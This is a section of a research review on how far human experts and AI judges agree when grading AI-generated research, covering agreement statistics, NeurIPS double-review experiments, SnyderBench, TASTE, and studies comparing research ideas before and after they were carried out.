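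For grading research, the low kappa is often the more useful result. In the table, A and B gave five fails in total, and only two of those matched because they both failed just one item. If the rubric is meant to catch fatal errors, this 40% agreement on fails matters more than the 98% agreement on passes. A grader who passed everything without reading would also score well on raw agreement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a kappa close to 0 for a criterion that about 93% of answers met, because an AI judge could be right 93% of the time by always marking it as met. If both graders pass every item, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

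On a scale with several points, plain kappa treats a 5 against a 6 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 6. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the choice of weights can change the result a lot. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale. They matched on five and were one point apart on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance, and 0.74 when it grew with the square of the distance. *Beyond Training* committed to squared weights before comparing any ratings, so the weights could not be chosen afterwards to give the highest figure. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 result that kappa with squared weights is equivalent to an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

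### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa and its weighted version need two graders who both mark every item. Many evaluations of research agents are less tidy: in the Agent Laboratory study, each volunteer saw only a few of the papers. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, with gaps in the data, and with categories or numbers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

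Alpha usually measures disagreement between numerical scores as their squared difference. In the example where the ICC was 0, the squared differences between the two scores for each paper are 0, 1, 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Two scores drawn at random from all eight have an average squared difference of 0.57. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 0.57, or about 0.125, slightly above the ICC because the two methods handle small samples differently. In the example where B was always two points more generous, alpha is 0.71. Alpha treats graders as interchangeable, so it counts a difference in severity as disagreement.

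*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that alpha lets the evaluator choose how to define distance. Its value depends on that choice, so two alphas are comparable only if they use the same definition.

### Agreement on pairs

When graders choose the better of two outputs, evaluators usually report how often two graders make the same choice. Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. An agreement rate of 70% is therefore 20 points above chance out of a possible 50, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.4. If graders can also declare a tie and use all three answers equally often, chance agreement drops to a third, and the same 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.55.

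Careful graders can still have a low agreement rate if the outputs are close in quality. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, experts preferred A to B in three out of four comparisons. Two such experts choosing independently would both pick A 56% of the time and both pick B 6% of the time, so they would agree about 62% of the time. If the two papers were equally good, the rate would be 50% however expert the graders were. An evaluator can raise the rate by pairing strong outputs with weak ones, just as a wide mix of papers raises an ICC.

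The number of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If graders disagree about one unusual paper out of fifteen, that disagreement can show up in all 14 pairs that include it.

### How many graders are enough?

The ICCs so far describe one grader's score. An evaluation that publishes the average of several graders depends on the reliability of that average, which is normally higher because individual errors partly cancel. If k graders make independent errors, averaging their scores divides the error variance by k and leaves V(q) unchanged. Writing r for the reliability of one grader gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

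reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.4, then 0.4 of the variance comes from quality and 0.6 from error. Averaging six graders reduces the error variance to 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, so the reliability of the average is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The formula gives the same answer: 6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8. Each additional grader raises the reliability by less than the one before.

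| Reliability of one grader | 2 graders | 3 graders | 6 graders | 10 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on a well-known dataset in which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words are. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had 0.95, as the formula predicts. They also repeated the rating twice with new raters. Using only two ratings per word pair, the formula closely predicted how well the averages from the two repeats would agree, even for averages of 13 raters.

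Evaluators can also use the formula to work out how many raters a study needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing by language models, sets a target reliability of 0.75 for the averaged score. Human ratings in an earlier collection of drawings had a single-rater reliability of 0.39, and at that level, reaching the target takes five raters per drawing. Six graders for each of 15 research papers would mean 90 expert reviews, which few evaluators can afford.

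### Errors that graders share

The formula fails if graders make the same mistakes. Shared errors distort comparisons when they favour some outputs over others. For example, all the graders might overrate polished writing, or belong to a school of thought that distrusts a certain method. A shared error that affects every output equally, such as scoring everything a point too low, doesn't change the ranking.

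The calculation counts such an error as quality because the graders agree on it. In the earlier example, one grader's reliability was 0.4. If only half of that 0.4 is quality and the other half is a shared taste for polish, the scores look exactly as before, and the formula still gives a reliability of 0.8 with six graders. But quality now accounts for only 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the variance in the averages. Even with a thousand graders it would account for only about half, because averaging reduces private errors but not shared ones.

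Kish's formula for effective sample size measures the loss in another way, as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

Here c is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. With a correlation of 0.2, six graders are worth three independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that above 2.6.

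Kohli could calculate this because 100 people had labelled every item, and their majority vote served as the right answer. Open-ended research has no such answer, so an evaluator cannot separate shared errors from real agreement using the scores alone. *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision* (2026) found that the precision of its AI panels rose from 0.59 with one judge to 0.85 with four, close to the 0.83 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The formula assumes that the judges share no biases, which the paper describes as almost certainly false. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats the formula's result as an upper bound, which is a sensible way to read it for human panels too.

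James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying each other's biases. The best protection is to choose graders who come from different institutions and favor different methods. They will probably agree less, but high agreement among them would be stronger evidence that their grades are sound.

The separate marks on one grader's form can also share errors, which makes the qualities seem more correlated than they are. *Measured or Real?* (2026) illustrates the size of such effects with simulated scores whose true correlation was 0.7. The estimated correlation was 0.15 too high when the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.3, and 0.29 too high when the errors had a correlation of 0.6.

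### What a report should state

An ICC of 0.8 could describe one very reliable grader, or the average of six graders whose single-grader ICC is 0.4. If it measures consistency, it could also hide large differences in how severely the graders score. In a guideline summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li ask authors to report the statistical model, whether the ICC refers to one rating or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval. Wong and Paritosh advise reporting both the single-grader and the averaged figure, since the first describes the grading process and the second describes the scores readers will use.

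The numbers of graders and outputs determine how far the coefficient can be trusted. If two graders score 15 papers and the consistency ICC is 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.75, so the data are consistent with both useless and good grading. With 60 papers, the interval narrows to roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Small samples also pull the estimate down slightly. By a formula in *Measured or Real?*, if the true reliability of an averaged score is 0.8, the estimate from 15 outputs will be about 0.03 too low on average. In *Beyond Training*, which had seven items, changing one rating would have raised the weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

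Verbal labels are a poor substitute for these details. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. A popular scale for kappa uses different cut-offs. On that scale, agreement across the seven pairs of ratings in *Beyond Training* is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with squared weights.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the analysis of biological images, reports most of what a reader needs to judge agreement between graders. One expert and an AI judge marked the same 922 rubric items from 20 agent runs. They agreed on 87% of the items, with a kappa of 0.67 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.73). The team calculated the interval by resampling whole runs, because items from the same run are not independent, and treating them as if they were could have made the interval too narrow. The AI judge passed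 27% of the items that the expert had failed, and failed 7% of those that the expert had passed.

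## How far do experts agree when they grade research?

The largest studies of how far graders agree have used research written by people. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. Studies of AI-written research have used far fewer outputs and graders, so the NeurIPS results are a useful baseline for them.

### Two committees for the same papers

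Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both groups covered the same range of expertise. Each paper had at least three reviewers from each group, and 166 papers completed the process.

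| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result. The committees did not know about the experiment, and they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

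Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The actual disagreement rate, 23.0%, was about a third lower. That figure may slightly understate disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 26.6%. However, some authors wrote detailed replies only for the copy with the better scores, which may have increased disagreement.

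Cortes and Lawrence also fitted the scoring model described earlier to about 6,000 reviews from 2014. The variance was 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for reviewer severity and 1.27 for noise. Once severity is removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers do not share. A single score typically differed from the reviewers' common view of a paper by about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale.

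They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each committee averaged at least three reviews, and if errors were independent, the fitted variances would imply a correlation of about 0.75 for averages of three. The gap is too large to attribute to chance. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and influence each other, so they share errors that the model counts as quality. A correlation of 0.55 implies that the reliability of a single reviewer is closer to 0.3 than to 0.5.

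The noise seems to extend beyond those two years. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. The disagreement in its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each matches what NeurIPS measured in 2021.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed both sets of reviews to the chairs who had handled the disputed papers, and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or a close earlier result that the other had missed. Others arose because the committees disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. For 24 papers, both committees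 were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One judged 29 papers good enough for a talk or a special mention and the other judged 25 good enough, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is barely more than chance would produce, although the chairs also considered how many people a paper would interest, which may be more subjective than its quality.

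Even people who know the work well disagree about it. In a related survey, the 2021 chairs asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better about a third of the time. Kirgis and colleagues cite the NeurIPS experiments as a reason not to rely on blind review, but the scores from their own expert graders in shadow evaluations may still contain a good deal of personal opinion.

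### Two experts and 21 lung cancer analyses

Agreement has been even lower when experts grade agents' outputs. Yao and colleagues, whose ICC of −0.15 was given earlier, tested whether a package of medical research skills improves AI-generated research. The package contains written procedures and analysis tools that an agent can use. Every output was for the same task: use public data on gene activity to find a set of genes that predicts which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Six models produced nine outputs without the package and twelve with it. Two experts scored all of them from 1 to 7 without knowing which had been produced with the package.

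Outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, and the others averaged 5.11. This 0.39-point difference is smaller than the average difference between the two experts' scores for the same output, which was 0.67 points.

That comparison alone does not invalidate the study, because a study with noisy graders can still detect a small effect if they grade enough outputs. The more serious problem is that the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.90, which includes zero. If the true effect is as large as the observed one, a study would need about 30 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yao and colleagues, who work for the company behind the package, call their result exploratory.

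The sample is also too small to measure the experts' agreement precisely. With 21 outputs and two graders, the 95% interval around an ICC of −0.15 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.3. This is evidence against good agreement on these outputs, but it cannot distinguish weak agreement from none. It is even weaker evidence about medical research in general, because all the outputs answered one question and had similar average scores. Yao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have needed more training with the form, or that the plans were hard to judge.

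The experts agreed only slightly more on methodology (ICC 0.02) than on overall quality. Four biomedical reviewers without specialist knowledge also assessed the outputs, two for each. Their ICC was 0.11 for quality but 0.45 for risk, the likelihood that an output contained errors or overstated its findings. The sample was small, so this difference may be due to chance.

### SnyderBench: good designs and good questions

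Hall and Myers asked graders to judge a study's design and its research question separately. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a political economist who was one of Hall's advisers. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good research taste. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, with an important question and a design that could answer it. This yielded more than 260 usable proposals.

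The graders were PhD candidates in American politics and AI models. They saw a model's proposal next to a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which, and made two choices:

- which design would more convincingly answer its own research question
- which proposal would teach us more about an important question or mechanism in American politics, if nobody knew the answers yet

Hall and Myers picked human graders who did not know Snyder's work well, to keep the comparison fair.

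GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers on design in only 9% of comparisons, and almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which leaves open whether the policy caused the difference. The 2026 models look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides whom a policy affects. Both the human and the AI graders rated almost all of these models above Snyder on design. Some of that advantage may come from the age of his papers, since many are decades old and the models could use methods that became standard later.

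On research questions, most models still lost to Snyder, and graders found the new questions substantially less valuable than leading work in the field. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better.

Hall and Myers offer two readings. Choosing an important question may be a skill that models have not yet learned. Or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field as varied as the study of politics, so models would have no target to aim for. They suggest that in the second case a good question might be a "relational good", Alex Imas's term for something people value because a human made it.

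The blind grading counts against this last suggestion, since graders who don't know who wrote a question can't favour it because a person asked it. The results also count against the idea that there is no target at all, because most of the models won fewer than the half of comparisons they would win if graders chose at random.

Graders can prefer Snyder's questions overall without agreeing, beyond chance, on particular cases. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question 70% of the time, but their exceptions are unrelated. They will make the same choice in 58% of comparisons, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. They would agree that Snyder's questions are generally better, but not on which AI questions come close. If the human graders were like this, models would still have something to learn, but the graders' choices would give little guidance on how to improve a particular question.

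The graders may also have been too inexperienced. A PhD candidate can learn in a course what makes a design convincing, but may need years in the field to develop a sense of which questions matter. Senior political scientists could grade the same pairs to test this. Graders could also judge the same pairs again some months later. If they repeated their choices but still disagreed with each other, their tastes would be stable but different. If they could not repeat their choices, a model could learn little from them.

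### TASTE: discussion and confidence

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to find the conditions under which experts do agree. TASTE is an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals by human researchers and asked it to infer what questions might have motivated them. After editing and adding to these questions, the team kept 45, each with three new proposals by Claude. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the 135 proposals, with four grading the proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical language-model idea, 3 an idea at the level of someone on a research fellowship, and 5 one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question,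 they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers in different pairs, who had not been part of the same discussion. The table shows how often these researchers preferred the same proposal for a question, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

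| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of selecting confident judgements. When judgements of every confidence level are counted, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could easily be chance, because the 68% is based on only 58 comparisons and its 95% interval is at least as wide as 56% to 80%. One researcher accounts for 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with others hardly changed, from 59% for all initial judgements to 62% for confident ones after discussion.

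### What the filters discard

For the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions. These conditions left 166 pairs, fewer than 2% of those available. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

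Other researchers agreed with the labels on an estimated 77% of these pairs. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team took a score for each from a randomly chosen member of the opposing pair and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The estimate ranged from 70% to 82% under other ways of choosing which pairs the limit removed, and leaving out the four most frequent proposals entirely gave about 70%.

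The 77% is therefore how often experts agree when one of them is sure and sees a large difference. The 53% before discussion is a better guide to how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general. The discarded pairs include the close calls, which are most of what a research group faces when choosing from a shortlist. The filters also left four of the ten researchers with no labels and one with 38 of the 92, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts that one person's taste.

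Even so, filtering is worthwhile because it leaves more room to tell good models from bad ones. Suppose each pair has a right answer and researchers make independent errors at the same rate. If they agree 53% of the time, each is right about 62% of the time, so a model with perfect judgement would score only about 62% against their labels. At 77% agreement, it would score about 87%.

Most pairs of proposals were probably close in quality, since the proposals were the best of many candidates and 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3. This may partly explain the low agreement before filtering. But agreement was also low in a side experiment with more varied proposals. Researchers compared the AI proposals with reworded human ones, and with simpler ones from the same model. They preferred each kind about half the time, and agreed with each other only about half the time. The experiment had no discussion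 or confidence rating, and Baig and colleagues think the reviewers needed more time.

### Better judgement or conformity?

When people discuss their scores, the scores tend to move closer together, but this alone is not evidence of better judgement. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct.

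Baig and colleagues compared researchers only with people outside their own discussion. This ruled out the simplest form of conformity, because giving in to a partner does not in itself bring someone closer to outsiders' scores. Averaging the two partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57% agreement with outsiders, no better than the 59% for confident researchers alone, so any real gain would have to come from what the partners told each other.

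The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
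| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

By talking, graders can correct a misreading or point out a missed paper, and those two causes account for about a quarter of the disagreements. They are less likely to settle a difference in priorities. In one case, one researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step and the other found it unoriginal. Neither changed their ranking after hearing the other's reasons.

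However, if discussion mainly corrected mistakes, agreement should have risen at every confidence level, but it fell at two of the three. Discussion may instead have changed who felt confident. A researcher who heard a good objection might keep the same scores but lower their confidence, which would remove a doubtful judgement from the strong group without improving it. That would still be useful for building a benchmark. Comparing the researchers with outsiders also cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares, and all ten researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre.

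Evidence from peer review suggests that discussion does little to make grades more consistent. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 for the first reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, in which panel discussion did not make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

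### Are models worse judges than researchers?

Fable 5, the best of the 19 models on TASTE, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored between 41% and 59%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

Part of the shortfall comes from a bias towards proposals that answer the question more directly, which the instructions told both models and researchers not to focus on. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it matched 69% of the labels on pairs written for different questions. It matched only 31% on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, often because of this bias. When the team hid the question, its score on those 18 pairs rose to 47%.

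Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than human researchers, but some readers objected that the comparison is uneven, because researchers talked to a colleague and revised their scores while models judged alone. Agreement among the researchers was clearly better than chance only when they had discussed the proposals and were confident. A fairer conclusion is that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A model can arguably weigh both sides in its own reasoning, and extra reasoning did help Fable 5. But most other models gained little from it, so it would be worth testing whether models improve when they debate each other.

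Readers also questioned whether the graders had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to grade 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. That is about ten minutes per proposal, which is enough to spot an obvious weakness but not to read the related work.

A different objection is that AI companies could use such a benchmark to improve their models' research taste in general, which would speed up all AI research along with safety research. TASTE alone is probably too small to have much of this effect. The method for collecting better labels could have a larger effect. Nobody yet knows how well taste learned in one field carries over to another.

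### Where graders agree and where they do not

The raw percentages in these studies are hard to compare because the level of chance agreement differs. Converting them to kappa helps:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, NeurIPS 2014 | 74% | 0.33 |
| Accept or reject, NeurIPS 2021 | 77% | 0.34 |
| Better of two joint papers, by co-authors | about 67% | 0.33 |
| Better of two safety proposals, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
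| Better of two safety proposals, confident and after discussion | 68% | 0.36 |
| Better of two proposals in the final TASTE set | 77% | 0.54 |

NeurIPS 2021 and the final TASTE set have the same raw agreement, but the conference figure is less impressive because most papers are rejected, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Each conference decision also draws on several reviewers, so two individual reviewers would probably agree less often.

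Experts are most likely to agree about defects that one of them can point out to the others, such as a wrong proof or an earlier paper with the same result. They may still miss such defects, and when the criteria are vague, they can disagree about what counts as one. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

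Importance is harder to agree on, because two experts can accept the same facts and weigh them differently. Expectations about what will work are somewhere in between. Experiments could settle many of them, but graders have to judge a proposal before anyone has run the experiments. Some of that uncertainty is gone once a paper is finished, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from grading proposals to complete research projects.

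The size of the difference between two proposals affects agreement at least as much as the kind of difference. When Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points instead of one between confident scores, agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. So agreement will probably fall if agents improve until most of their papers are close to the acceptance threshold.

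## Does a high expert score mean the research is good?

A score is reliable if graders agree on it, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case the quality of the research. Validity is much harder to check because nobody has a separate measure of quality to compare the scores with.

Reliability limits how valid a score can be. If a score has a reliability of r, its correlation with true quality can be at most √r. A single NeurIPS reviewer's score has a reliability of around 0.3, so its correlation with true quality can be at most about 0.55. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because graders who share a bias can agree perfectly on scores that have little to do with quality.

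A paper's later reception is a rough substitute for the missing measure. Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 and found that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. Citations also depend on fashion and reputation, but the pattern suggests that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

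### Faults that the paper does not show

Some flaws don't show in the text of a paper. *The more you automate, the less you see* tested whether a classifier could detect four kinds of flaw in AI-written research. The classifier did about as well as chance when it had only the paper, and much better on all four when it also had the logs and code. Human experts might learn more from a paper than a classifier does, but they can't see a flaw that the paper leaves out either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. One credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that no other reviewer could have found from the manuscript.

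The workshop paper by AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the acceptance threshold had a fault of this kind. It tested whether penalizing abrupt changes in a neural network's internal representations would help the network solve new arithmetic expressions, and concluded that it did not. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's developers then examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets. A network can answer a question it has already seen from memory, so the test is weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap.

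Those reviewers also had trouble understanding the paper's text. The developers warned that its unclear description might lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its running memory), when it actually applied to the input embeddings (the numbers that stand for each symbol). The reviewer who gave the highest score, 7 out of 10, made this mistake when describing the method and reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. The other published review gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

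More time would have helped with the misreading, but probably not with the overlap unless the reviewers also had the code. Reviewers may also lack the relevant expertise. Kirgis and colleagues point out that conferences now rely on software to match papers with reviewers, so many reviews come from people who are inexperienced or work on something else. Reviewers also tend to take reported results on trust, and some of the agents' papers that Lee and colleagues collected failed integrity checks.

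### Scoring ideas before anyone has tried them

A grader who reads a proposal has even less to go on, because there are no results yet. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had experts compare proposals by people and by an AI agent. The team recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. The team also picked the best AI ideas by hand to make a third set.

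Polished writing could have decided the result, so the team had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer (1,186 words against 902), which can make a plan look more thorough. A rewrite that keeps all the content would leave most of that difference in place.

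Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty, the hand-picked AI proposals 5.81, and the human proposals 4.84. The AI proposals' lead in novelty held up in three statistical tests. They scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that gap could be due to chance.

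The human proposals were not the writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on.

There were already signs that the scores might be a poor guide to results. The reviewers' overall marks correlated at 0.85 with their scores for excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility, which is whether they thought the idea could be carried out.

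The reviewers also agreed little with each other. The team split them at random into halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement measured the same way was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues think the missing experimental results are the most likely reason for the difference.

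### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the follow-up study, tested these scores by having 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea from a topic they had chosen, without knowing whether it was one of the 19 written by people or the 24 written by the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and a four-page paper, and could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, with access to both the papers and the code, wrote 181 blind reviews.

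| Average score (of 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every mark at first, but lower at the end. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. The evidence that their scores fell further is much stronger. The overall score dropped by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the human ideas, and the difference between the drops was statistically significant on all four marks.

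Worse execution is unlikely to explain the 1.9-point fall. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The people working on AI ideas put in fewer hours (94 compared with 113), but knew their topics slightly better. Luck probably explains a little of the fall. In the first study, AI proposals averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, while the 24 that researchers carried out averaged 6.0. If that extra half point was luck, a second set of reviewers would have scored those 24 about half a point lower even without any experiments, but most of the fall would remain unexplained.

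A better explanation, judging by the written comments, is that many reviewers scored the proposals as if the methods would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Once there were results, reviewers based their scores heavily on them. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and badly chosen measures, problems that hardly anyone had raised at the proposal stage.

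An ambitious study is also easier to propose than to carry out. One AI proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the substitution. In total, six AI ideas lost a human study in this way, compared with none of the human-written ideas. Excluding those six does not change the main result. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist.

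The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since the proposed methods stayed the same. Disappointing results may have led reviewers to give lower scores on every criterion. Reviewers also spent longer on each paper than the first group had spent on each proposal, so they may have found more earlier work, although that should have lowered the scores for human ideas too.

Some of the AI ideas that seemed novel may have been taken from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to look for similarities with existing work. The experts judged 24% to be paraphrased or substantially borrowed, and none of these credited the original. That figure may be too high because the experts were told to look for copying. But a grader asked only to rate novelty could easily miss a known method under a new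 name.

### What a proposal's score can predict

Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored best beforehand scored best afterwards. The correlation between the two rounds of overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The correlation for AI ideas' excitement scores was −0.32.

These figures are less damning than they look, because the samples are tiny. The 95% intervals for the two overall correlations run from about −0.48 to 0.32 and from −0.32 to 0.57. Noise in both sets of scores also hides any real relationship. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, then

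observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

If the proposal scores had a reliability of 0.4 and the scores for finished work had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.25, which both intervals include. So expert scores for proposals may have some predictive value, but this study found no sign of it.

The labels in benchmarks such as TASTE come from experts who read proposals that nobody had carried out. A model that learns to match those labels has learned what experienced researchers like, which may not be what works. Evaluators still use expert scores as evidence that ideas are good. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts scored AI-generated plans, and the best workflows got about 4.17 out of 5 for novelty.

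A better form could at least ask separately how likely the method is to work and how valuable the result would be if it did. Evaluators could then carry out a random sample of the proposals to check the forecasts. In 2025, Si and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually do this work. The agents in the shadow evaluations completed nearly all of their engineering without help, so using agents may now be practical for ideas that are inexpensive to test, such as new prompts. Someone would have to check that the experiments were large enough, because those in the shadow evaluations were too small.

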